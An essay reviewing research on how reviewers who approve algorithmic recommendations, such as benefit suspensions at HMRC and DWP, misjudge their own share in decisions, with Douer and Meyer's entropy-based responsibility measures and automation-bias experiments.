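# Self-deception about who decided when people approve AI recommendations, and oversight designs that can prevent it

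## What a person does when approving a recommendation

Many organisations use software to recommend decisions about people, and require an employee, the reviewer, to approve each recommendation before it takes effect. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". Benefits agencies use it for suspected fraud, courts for bail, and hospitals for diagnoses. Governments rely on it heavily. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms.

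Lawyers use the phrase "in the loop" a little more loosely. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, apply it to anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, as opposed to someone "on the loop", who oversees the whole process. The narrower sense, in which nothing happens until the person acts, is more useful for describing approval.

Reviewers can misjudge their own part in a decision. Some may believe that the system made a decision they could have stopped, while others may follow the system and believe that the choice was entirely their own. To tell when these beliefs are false, we need to be careful about what "decide" means, and an example makes this easier.

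### A caseworker stops a payment

In a hypothetical case, a caseworker in a benefits office opens the next item in her queue. The screen shows a claimant's name, the amount he receives, the words "probably no longer resident" and a recommendation to suspend payment. She can open his file, but that takes several minutes. She can approve the recommendation by pressing a button, but to reject it she must also write her reasons. She approves it, the payment stops that night and a letter goes out. When the claimant rings to ask who did this, she tells him that the system flagged him. When she thinks about it later, she feels that she did not really decide anything.

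If she had pressed the other button, that would have been an override, which is a reviewer's decision to reject or change the system's recommendation.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, used a process close to this in 2025. The Home Office compared Child Benefit records with airline data and returned the names of claimants who seemed to have left the country. HMRC staff then suspended the payments and wrote to ask for proof of residence. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes what followed. The tool compared two databases, which is simpler than most of what is called AI, but the approval step has the same parts.

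Approving a recommendation begins with what the system shows. The imagined caseworker gets a conclusion and a few words of explanation. Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit claims got less. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a civil servant who had to review each flagged case by hand with no information about why the system had given it a high risk score. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) deliberately withholds even the score. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, a model selects requests for early benefit payments that look fraudulent, and an employee approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know that the model sent the case. DWP also mixes in control cases, so a case's presence in the queue is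 weaker evidence of fraud. The employee can hardly defer to the model's assessment, though the model has still chosen most of the cases she reviews.

What the reviewer can check also matters. HMRC knew that airline data recorded intended journeys, including cancelled trips, and missed people who flew out and came back by ferry or train. In its pilot, experienced staff therefore looked for signs of continuing employment in payroll tax records before contacting anyone, which removed 12% of the matches. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after claims had been suspended. HMRC later confirmed that 59% of the 23,794 suspended claims were eligible and 38% were fraudulent or incorrect.

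Those figures do not measure how badly the staff judged, because HMRC had begun letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably made it easier to pass. But a simplified payroll check that HMRC brought back in the autumn led to the automatic reinstatement of 5,327 payments. The evidence had been in HMRC's own records, but checking it was not the job of the people approving the suspensions, and in HMRC's view they lacked the skill to do it.

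A reviewer's options depend on more than which buttons the interface offers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work. They also suggest that a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may avoid overriding when she has no good explanation ready. The caseworker's box for written reasons is a milder form of this requirement, since she can still override the recommendation but doing so takes more work.

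In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. Participants could also reject everything. Those with one selectable action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, while two, four and six options produced no significant differences. The one-option group rejected the action in only 22 of about 700 decisions, presumably because rejecting it did nothing to save the drone. The participants were online volunteers with no real drone to lose, but the experiment suggests that a formal right to refuse can amount to little when the only alternative to "approve" does nothing to solve the problem.

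Official descriptions become unclear about the next part of the step, which is what takes effect. HMRC stopped Child Benefit payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and ended entitlement later if the claimant failed to prove residence or did not reply. It told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making at either point, and that staff suspended payments manually, following guidance. Yet The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reported a spokesman as saying that HMRC would no longer "automatically" stop payments before contacting parents. Both statements can be true if staff routinely suspend every case that reaches them, because a person then performs each suspension but the result is as predictable as if no person had.

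DWP had a similar history with another fraud detector. "We used to suspend all the cases and now we don't suspend," one of its officials told MPs in January 2024, as Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist* reported. A spokesperson said that a member of staff had always made the final decision to determine fraud or error. That statement covers the finding of fraud, which in some cases comes months after the claimant loses income. A policy officer at the charity Z2K pointed out in the same article that claimants cannot formally challenge a suspension, because it does not count as a decision to close the claim. So the action that hurts the claimant may be separate from the one the department calls a decision, and different people may take each.

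Finally, someone has to tell the claimant about the decision. HMRC's letter announced the suspension and asked for evidence within a month. For people who had travelled to most European countries, the letter ran to 14 pages with over 70 questions. Claimants who lost their entitlement could ask HMRC to reconsider and could then appeal. HMRC also handled more than 22,500 calls and set up a dedicated team for them, so a claimant who called to ask who had made the decision could easily reach someone who hadn't made it. Dutch parents fared worse. Amnesty International found that for years they got no answer about what they had done wrong.

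### Four meanings of "I decided"

The caseworker's thought that she "did not really decide" may be true or false depending on what she means. Philosophers of law have long made a similar point about the word "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in distinguishing between being a cause of something, having duties that come with a role, being liable to legal sanction, and being morally responsible. "I decided" has a similar range of meanings.

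It can mean that she had the authority to refuse. Whether she has that authority depends on her job and on what her screen lets her do, even if she never uses it. In the imagined office she has it, but she would lack it if her manager had ordered staff to suspend every flagged claim.

Approving a recommendation can mean that the caseworker looked at the file, weighed what was there and formed a judgement that the man had probably moved abroad. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) applies this standard to academics who use AI to help write peer reviews. The test is whether the reviewer understood, endorsed and could defend the judgements in the report, which cannot be determined just from knowing that AI was involved. By the same standard, a caseworker can adopt a recommendation and fully own it, provided she could explain why it is right. If she approves it without forming any judgement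 on the case, she is rubber-stamping.

Third, she may mean that she made a difference to the outcome. The effect of her click is easy to confuse with the effect of her judgement. Porter and colleagues suggest a standard legal test of causation, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The click meets this test because the recommendation, the click and the payment software together stop the money, and the other two would not stop it without the click. So even a caseworker who clicked without looking at the case helped to cause the suspension.

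Even so, her judgement may have contributed nothing. One test is to keep the recommendation fixed and imagine a different file. If she would still have approved the recommendation had the file held last week's payslip from a local employer, her reading of the file did not affect the outcome. Another test is to keep the file fixed and imagine the opposite recommendation. If she would then have let the payment run, her decision depended on the recommendation, though she credits the evidence. Causal responsibility measures how much a reviewer's own judgement contributed in this sense, and researchers have quantified it.

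The two imagined changes also help distinguish rubber-stamping from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without giving other evidence its due weight. A caseworker with automation bias may read the whole file. She sees a gap in the man's employment record and, because she has already read "probably no longer resident" on the screen, takes it as a sign of emigration when she might otherwise have thought of illness. Green describes two kinds of mistake that result from this bias. In a commission error, the reviewer accepts bad advice despite contrary evidence, and in an omission error, she fails to act because the system raised no alert. The caseworker can make a commission error on the case in front of her, while omission errors concern all the claims that never reached her queue.

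Finally, "I decided" can mean that she is answerable for what happened: others may fairly ask her to explain and justify it, and may blame her if she cannot. Who is legally answerable is a separate question. Sterz and colleagues argue that moral responsibility requires the power to affect the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation and control over one's own actions. The Dutch civil servant with an unexplained score lacks sufficient knowledge, at least if the file gave no other way to test the suspicion. A department can still put such a person's name on the decision. Green thinks that departments do roughly this, and that human oversight policies let agencies and vendors shift accountability for an algorithm's harms to front-line staff.

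The caseworker's private thought, "I did not really decide", can be true in some of these senses and false in others. Suppose she approved without opening the file. Then she formed no judgement, and her judgement made no difference, but she did have the authority to refuse. She is also answerable, partly because she could have opened the file and did not, which is a much weaker excuse than having no file to open. Suppose instead that she had read everything and agreed with the system, and would have refused had the evidence been different. Then the thought is false in all four senses. She approved what the system recommended in both cases, so an observer can learn very little from her agreement alone.

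Ordinary people seem to keep at least some of these senses apart. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, participants attributed clearly more of the task, authority, power and obligation to humans than to AI systems. They attributed causal responsibility, blame, praise and liability to both in similar degree. Blame thus followed the pattern of causation in these ratings, rather than that of authority. If reviewers think about themselves in the same way, a reviewer who feels she was hardly a cause may conclude that she is hardly to blame, without giving much thought to the authority she held. This is a guess, since the study did not test reviewers' views of themselves.

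### Which beliefs are mistaken

Felt responsibility is how responsible the reviewer reports being. It differs from all four senses because it is her own account, which may not match what she did. Finding the mismatches requires knowing, for each approval, whether the reviewer's judgement shaped the outcome and whether she believes it did.

| | She believes her judgement shaped the outcome | She believes it did not |
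|---|---|---|
| **Her judgement shaped the outcome** | Accurate: she decided and knows it | Disowning |
| **Her judgement did not shape the outcome** | Over-claiming | Accurate about her influence, but disowning if she also concludes that she could not have decided otherwise |

Disowning is believing that one did not decide when one had the authority and the ability to decide otherwise. The clearest example is a caseworker who read the file, would have rejected the recommendation on different evidence, and later remembers only that the system stopped the payment. A caseworker who rubber-stamps, in the bottom right cell, is a harder case. She is right that her judgement added nothing, but if she concludes that there was never anything for her to decide, she is wrong about her authority. That mistake is probably easy to make. A participant in the drone experiment who had only one usable button,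 or a DWP official under the old practice of suspending every case, would have much better reason to say "I did not decide".

Over-claiming is believing that a choice came from one's own judgement when the system largely determined it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which examined how people change their moral judgements after seeing an AI's view, reports a possible case. One participant who had read the AI's reasoning admitted to "something of a hint" but still felt that "I was making this decision entirely on my own". This may be over-claiming, or it may be accurate, since people can find an AI's argument sound and make it their own, as they do with arguments from other people. We can't tell which from the quotation, because nobody knows what this participant would have chosen had the AI argued the other way.

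Surveys have the same problem on a larger scale. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) found that, among academics who used language models while reviewing for a 2026 machine-learning conference, 68.6% reported no change in their sense of ownership over their reviews, 20.3% reported more and 11.1% less. These percentages don't show how much of the thinking the reviewers did themselves. A reviewer whose sense of ownership fell may have correctly noticed that the model had done much of it.

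In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), respondents tied ownership to who had led the process and made the decisions along the way. Asked whether they could have done the task without AI, 42% said "definitely yes" for high-ownership tasks, compared with 63% for low-ownership tasks. This could reflect over-claiming, but someone who leads a piece of work makes a real contribution even if they lack the skill to carry it out. The benefits caseworker has less basis for claiming ownership. She did not choose the case, frame the question or draft the answer, so she can contribute only through the judgement she makes before clicking to approve.

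Feeling responsible also may not change what people do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of drivers in self-driving cars who said overall that they accepted responsibility. Their sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects, did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. Similarly, a caseworker might sincerely say that the decisions are hers and still approve the next forty recommendations without opening a file.

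### False beliefs and lies

Both errors in the table are beliefs, and a reviewer's words are imperfect evidence of what she believes. A caseworker might tell an angry man who has lost his Child Benefit, "The system flagged you." This is literally true, but she may know that she could have refused the recommendation and hope that he won't ask. In that case she is misleading him to avoid blame, and has not disowned the decision in her own mind. If she would give the same account in an anonymous questionnaire, to a friend, or to herself, she more likely believes it.

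A false belief is self-deception only when some motive keeps the person believing it despite evidence they have. A caseworker who handled two hundred files this week and has forgotten that she read one of them is merely mistaken.

Departments and reviewers often have opposing reasons for saying who decided. Twenty of the 41 policies in Green's survey restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a department has reason to stress that a person was involved. The reviewer has reason to stress the system's role once a decision turns out badly. HMRC's assurance to the auditors that its staff made the decisions is therefore good evidence of the official procedure, but almost no evidence of whether the temporary workers who suspended payments felt they were making decisions or just completing the last stage of a data match.

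To find out whether reviewers understand their own part in a decision, researchers need to record what a reviewer believes she contributed and test what she actually contributed by varying the recommendation or the evidence. Such studies could show how often reviewers understate or overstate their part, what causes each error, and whether a different screen, workload or rule would give people a more accurate idea of what they did.

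## Measuring the reviewer's share in a decision

A caseworker who says "I hardly decided anything" is mistaken only if she decided more than she thinks. Warnings about AI often leave out this condition. *Rethinking personhood and agency*, for instance, warns that users may "erroneously" play down their own responsibility and excuse harmful outcomes by saying that "the system decided". Some users who said this would be wrong, but a clerk under orders to approve everything would be describing the job fairly. Telling these cases apart requires some measure of who decided.

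A reviewer's job description and screen usually show whether she had the authority to refuse the AI's recommendation. Her causal responsibility for the decision is much harder to establish.

A measure of the reviewer's share in a decision needs to capture the effect of her judgement. A formula based only on whether her action made the difference doesn't do this. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes one such formula, used by psychologists, before proposing a different measure. The formula gives each person a responsibility of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that person's action decisive. Suppose two officials both vote to suspend a payment and one vote is enough. Neither vote is decisive, but each would be if the other official voted differently, so N is 1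 and each official's responsibility is 1/2. A lone caseworker whose approval the system needs has an N of 0, so her responsibility is always 1, whether she studied the file or clicked without looking.

### Predicting the reviewer from the recommendation

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, instead start by asking how well an observer who sees only the system's recommendations could predict the reviewer's actions. If the observer can predict every action, the reviewer adds nothing of her own.

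To put a number on this they use entropy, a measure of how uncertain an observer is about something before learning it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that always lands heads has none, and a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has 0.286 bits, because someone who always bets on heads will rarely be surprised. In general, if X can take several values x with probabilities p(x), its entropy is

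H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Now let X be the reviewer's action and Y the system's output. The reviewer's responsibility is

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The denominator is the observer's uncertainty about the reviewer's action before seeing the recommendation, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The numerator equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the uncertainty about the action and recommendation together minus the uncertainty about the recommendation alone. (Several of the researchers' later papers misprint the last term as H(X).) The score runs from 0, when the recommendation fixes the action, to 1, when the recommendation does not help predict it.

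Suppose a system recommends granting 70% of benefit claims and refusing 30%. A reviewer who always follows it scores 0, and one whose choices are independent of the recommendations scores 1. A third reviewer follows the system but reverses a random 5% of its grants and a random 5% of its refusals. She ends up granting 68% of claims, and a 68/32 split has an entropy of 0.904 bits. For someone who knows the recommendation, the uncertainty about her decision is only 0.286 bits, because she follows the system 95% of the time. Dividing 0.286 by 0.904 gives her a score of about 0.32.

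A score of 0.32 is surprisingly high for someone who changed one outcome in twenty. Entropy measures unpredictability, and rare exceptions account for a lot of it, so the score does not mean that she decided 32% of the claims. If she told a researcher "I decide about one case in twenty", she would be right, but anyone who compared her answer directly with the score would wrongly conclude that she was understating her share.

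### Where the score goes wrong

The formula includes the reviewer's actions and the system's output but no information about the claimants, so it cannot distinguish good overrides from bad ones. A reviewer who catches the system's worst mistakes gets the same score as one who overrides at random, if both reverse the same proportion of each kind of recommendation. An office could therefore raise its staff's scores by telling them to override at random.

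Careful agreement causes the opposite problem. Suppose a reviewer reads every file and independently reaches the same conclusion as the system each time. The recommendation predicts her action perfectly, so she scores 0, the same as someone who approves every recommendation without opening a file. The system's unique contribution is also 0, because her actions predict its recommendations perfectly. Douer and Meyer state explicitly that they measure a person's *unique* share, so a score of 0 does not mean that the human did nothing.

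Randomising the recommendations would distinguish these reviewers. If the researcher chooses "grant" or "refuse" by lottery, the recommendation is unrelated to the file. The careful reviewer still judges the file and so now often disagrees with the system, while the rubber-stamper follows it as before. The table gives the scores the formula would produce if the lottery kept the 70/30 proportion.

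| Reviewer | Score from ordinary records | Score with randomised recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything without looking | 0 | 0 |
| Judges each file herself and always agrees with the system | 0 | 1 |
| Reverses a random 5% | 0.32 | 0.32 |

A reviewer who overrides at random still gets undeserved credit. To detect this, the researcher must also vary the evidence while holding the recommendation fixed, and check whether the reviewer's overrides change with the evidence. In a working benefits office, a deliberately wrong recommendation could cost someone a month's income, so it would be safer to run either test on invented claims slipped into the queue.

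Scoring the caseworker who stops payments raises another problem, because her queue contains only claims that the system has flagged. The recommendation is always "suspend", so it does not help predict which claims she will spare, and the formula gives her the maximum score of 1 even if she spares only one in a thousand. The calculation has to include the claims that never reached her. If the system flags 2% of all claims and she spares 5% of those, her score across all claims is about 0.04, which describes her part in the office's work much better.

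Counterfactual measures compare what happened with what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses one to assign blame, with a discount that depends on how much effort each way of making the decision takes. The discount seems sensible for a caseworker who needs several minutes to open a file. But if the only change considered is her pressing the other button, the measure counts every reviewer with a working veto as decisive, just as the 1/(N+1) formula does.

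People don't consistently reason this way when they judge responsibility. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 participants 16 simulated commutes in which a person and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. The commutes came in pairs that differed only in whether they would have arrived on time if the person had made the other choice about who should drive. Participants rated the person about 6.5 points out of 100 more responsible when the other choice would have prevented the delay, but the range of uncertainty around that difference included zero. A model based only on how long each party had driven was the best fit for 21 of the 50 participants, more than any other model. So if researchers ask reviewers "How responsible were you?", some may answer about what they could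 have changed and others about how much of the work they did.

### What people contribute and what they think they contribute

Douer and Meyer also used their formula to calculate how much a perfectly rational person *should* contribute. Their example was an imagined weapon that identifies targets and needs an operator's approval to fire. The operator has some information of her own, and how much she should rely on it depends on her sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell targets from harmless objects. Her responsibility falls below 20% once the system's sensitivity is more than double hers, and it is close to zero at more than triple. It rises again if the designers disagree strongly with her about how serious different mistakes are, because she then has reason to distrust even an accurate system.

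The calculation gives the same score whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless she stops it. Douer and Meyer conclude that a demand to keep a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. The scores are equal partly because the model ignores time, and a weapon that waits gives its operator more time. But an operator can score low without being lazy or biased, because if the machine is much better than she is, doing her job well means mostly agreeing with it.

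Real people may behave differently, and may misjudge what they do. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments that tested this with students at Tel Aviv University. Participants played a factory's quality inspector. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped, so participants couldn't be sure which items were defective. A red or green square showed an automatic classifier's verdict. The participant then accepted or rejected the item and learned at once whether that was correct. Forty percent of items were defective, and participants lost twice as many points for accepting a defective item as for rejecting a good one.

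The first experiment had 60 participants. Half were weak inspectors because the two kinds of rectangle they saw overlapped heavily. For the other half, the overlap was small. Everyone did 100 trials with a weak classifier, which was right about 69% of the time, and 100 with a strong one, which was right about 87%. The first 50 trials with each were for learning. In the second experiment, all 30 participants were weak inspectors with strong classifiers, one of which had a very different threshold. It caught nearly every defective item but also flagged 65% of the good ones.

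After using each classifier, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had used its indications, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. Douer and Meyer averaged the answers, reversing two of them so that a higher number meant a larger contribution by the participant.

| Inspector and classifier | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Participants' own rating (1–7) |
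|---|---|---|---|
| Weak inspector, weak classifier | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak inspector, strong classifier | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong inspector, weak classifier | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong inspector, strong classifier | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: weak inspector, strong classifier | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: the same, with a different threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The predictions were good except when weak inspectors had a strong classifier with a threshold that suited them. A rational person would then have contributed 12%, but participants contributed 46% and 43%, which Douer and Meyer attribute to people overestimating their own ability. This made the participants less accurate than the classifier alone in both experiments. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the colour of the square. A reviewer's share in a decision can therefore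 be too large as well as too small, at least if the aim is accuracy.

Participants' ratings rose and fell with their measured responsibility, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six rows of the table. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their own contribution "quite accurately". It is encouraging that people noticed when they were contributing less, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Douer and Meyer normalised the ratings and the measured scores before comparing them, which removed any difference in overall level. If every participant had understated their part by the same amount, the correlation would have been just as high. Six group averages are also weak evidence of whether any particular person was right.

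Douer and Meyer tested what linked the experimental conditions to participants' ratings of their own contribution. The strongest link was participants' opinion of the classifier, which mattered more than what they had actually contributed. They may have reasoned that because the classifier was excellent, they couldn't have added much. That inference was usually sound in this experiment, since people relied more on the better classifier. But a reviewer who admires a system and still checks its work thoroughly could make the same inference and deny her part in decisions she had shaped. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because participants rated the classifier and themselves in the same questionnaire.

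Douer and Meyer also asked participants whether "a human remains responsible for the classification process" when using the system. In the first experiment, weak inspectors with the strong classifier gave this a rating of 4.3, though they rated their own contribution at 2.5. Douer and Meyer treat the answers as ratings of another person's responsibility and, after normalising again, find that people judge themselves and others alike. But participants may have thought the question was about who must answer for the result, which would explain the higher rating.

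The participants were mostly engineering students who learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of benefit claims may wait months for that feedback, or never get it, so they have much less chance to learn what they contribute to decisions.

### How it looks to someone else

A follow-up, *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), put 60 engineering students into pairs. One did the inspection task while the other sat behind and watched. All the inspectors were weak, and with the strong classifier they again contributed far more than they should have, 49% where the model predicted 12%. They rated their contribution at 4.5 with the weak classifier and 2.5 with the strong one. The observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, a smaller difference. The inspectors also thought they were better than the weak classifier,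 although the experiment had made the two equally good. They apparently judged the machine by its mistakes and were more forgiving of their own.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a much wider gap at a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor reports that one of the factory's 30 milk tanks is empty, a control-room operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk, and within about five minutes the production line starts turning out green product.

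A suspicious operator can climb a ladder and look inside the tank, which takes 15 minutes and costs the factory about 750 shekels in lost production. Flushing a tank that still has milk in it costs 5,040 shekels on average. Operators remember roughly when they last filled each tank and think they can tell a full one from an empty one 90% of the time. But only about one alert in 4,000 is false, so even when an operator believes the tank is full, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. In that case, checking costs about 748 shekels on average and pressing the button about 11, so the best strategy is to obey every alert. An operator who does so is completely predictable from the sensor, and his responsibility is zero.

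The researchers then gave five employees a description of an operator who obeyed a false alert and lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator said the man in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held him fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed with them. When the loss was 2,000 shekels and the alert more plausible, the supervisor and the two managers held him only partly responsible. In a third story, the operator did climb the ladder, found the tank empty and delayed production. Most of the employees thought he had done the right thing, but three of the five still held him responsible for the delay.

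Douer and colleagues suggest that the managers were making something like the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and overlook their circumstances. They also call the ratings anecdotal, which is fair because the ratings came from five people, one of whom was judging his own job.

The managers had a better case than the zero implies, however. They complained that the operator had not consulted the shift supervisor, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier. A full tank lasts about four hours. The model allows only two responses, flushing the tank or climbing the ladder, and leaves out a quick call to a colleague. If such a call takes almost no effort, obeying every alert may no longer be the best strategy, and the operator's choice is no longer settled in advance. The zero also does not apply to the story in which he went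 to check, because there he departed from the strategy that produced it. And even where the model is right, it shows only that an ideal operator's judgement adds nothing, not that this operator was unable to climb the ladder.

Other research also finds that observers judge the human harshly. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* reports this finding from a study in which participants divided responsibility between a driver, the car and its manufacturer. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), the researchers swapped the roles of a human and an AI in a story about hacking bank accounts, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human carried them out. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause and more to blame. A manager's opinion is therefore a poor standard for judging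 whether a reviewer has underestimated her own part.

### Judging a single past decision

The entropy score is an average over many decisions, so it doesn't measure how much the operator contributed on the morning the milk turned green. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) set out three retrospective measures. The first, for repeated decisions, applies the original formula to past records, provided that the reviewer and the system behaved consistently over the period. The other two, for a single decision, measure how much of the information came from the person and how reasonable the person's action was.

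The measure of information compares three estimates of how likely it is that, say, a transaction is fraudulent. One uses only what the system reported, another uses only what the person observed, and the last combines both in the best possible way. The person's share is

(distance from combined to system-only) / (distance from combined to system-only + distance from combined to person-only)

where "distance" is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, called the Jensen–Shannon distance. If the combined estimate is the same as the system's, the person added nothing and scores 0.

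In the researchers' example, a system raises an alarm that, taken alone, puts the chance of a real problem at 72%. The person's own observation puts it at 1%, and combining the two gives 8%. The distance from the combined estimate is 0.58 for the system's estimate and 0.16 for the person's, so the person supplied 79% of the information, although the system is generally more accurate. The person dismisses the alarm, but it turns out to have been correct.

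To judge whether dismissing the alarm was reasonable, Douer and Meyer compare the expected payoff of the chosen action with that of the best one available. They raise *e* to the power of each expected payoff and divide the first result by the second. Dismissing the alarm had the higher expected payoff, so it scores 1 despite the bad outcome. This sensibly avoids judging people by their luck, but scores between 0 and 1 mean little because they depend on the units used for the payoffs. One of the researchers' examples scores 78%, but it would have scored about 9% if they had counted the same payoffs in units a tenth of the size.

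The measure of information works better than the entropy score for a reviewer who agrees with the system after careful work. If her own evidence and the system's output support the same conclusion equally strongly, she scores 0.5. A caseworker who approves without opening the file has no evidence of her own and scores 0. But the calculation assumes that people make the best use of whatever they have seen, so a caseworker who opened the file without taking it in would score as high as one who read every line. The office's computer could record that she had opened the file, but not whether she had thought about its contents.

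## How review turns into routine approval

A caseworker who reviews an AI's recommendations to stop benefit payments will probably open every file on her first day. If the recommendations keep proving sensible, she may come to open one file in ten, and none on a busy afternoon. She can stop judging cases without ever deciding to. Each approval is recorded as the same click whether or not she opened the file, so she can learn little from her record about how much of the judgement is still hers.

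### The flight-simulator experiments

Psychologists studied this change in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, when Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked whether computers that help pilots also make them less watchful. Aviation Today (2000) brought one of their experiments to the industry's attention, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told that group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

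Students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while students without it overlooked 0.18. Besides these omission errors, the aided students made commission errors. They followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions although the correct information was on their screens, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The two errors seem to need different remedies. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka taught some participants about both kinds of error. Those participants followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed about as many unannounced events as everyone else. Adding a second crew member didn't reduce either error, and neither did putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction.

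Relying on the aid was still a reasonable strategy. In the first experiment, aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and unaided students to 83.68. Someone who always followed the aid would have got 88 right. The aided students caught nearly half of the aid's twelve failures but lost most of that gain by making mistakes on events the aid had handled correctly.

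Participants who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. They answered that question after the flights, so the feeling may have caused the errors or may have come from relying on the aid.

### How a reviewer stops judging cases

A long run of correct recommendations gives a reviewer good reason to expect the next one to be correct, but a very short run may not be enough. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some workers saw three correct figures first and others saw three wrong ones, but this made no real difference to how they judged the next seven.

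The extra caution people show after a system fails may not last, though. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with an AI agent whose output sometimes contained a defect that nothing on the screen pointed out. Participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a single good result can undo much of the effect of a bad one. After hundreds of good results, a caseworker may be unable to say whether she agrees because of what is in the file or out of habit.

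Rare errors are also harder to spot, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports it in people labelling images. In one of the paper's studies, combining more people's judgements raised the miss rate for rare targets. A majority vote will usually miss what most individuals miss, so adding a second approver may not solve the problem.

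*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that checking a system's output can take more effort as the system improves. Even so, fewer errors may get through. Suppose a system wrongly recommends suspending 100 of every thousand claims, and a caseworker catches 80% of these mistakes. If the system improves to 10 mistakes per thousand and she catches only 40%, wrong suspensions fall from 20 to 6. Claimants are better off, but she now corrects 4 cases instead of 80. She also has few chances to find out whether she would notice a mistake, because a month without a known error looks the same to her whether or not she was checking closely.

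Lack of time can also turn review into routine approval. If each file takes five minutes to read, 200 files a week take almost 17 hours, so a manager who allows a reviewer ten hours has in effect decided that some files will go unread. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not change that rate, however, though it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger. Hurry may do most of its harm by stopping people from examining a case at all, but this experiment could not test that because the experts had to make their own estimates before seeing the AI's.

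Disagreeing usually takes more work than agreeing. Beck's team asked half their workers to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. Those workers marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more of the AI's errors. They also changed fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for the other workers. The extra work apparently discouraged good and bad objections alike. The box in which the caseworker must write her reasons could have the same effect, and she may find it hard to notice. She will probably remember giving up on a rejection she had started to write, but she can easily mistake a faint doubt she never pursued for agreement.

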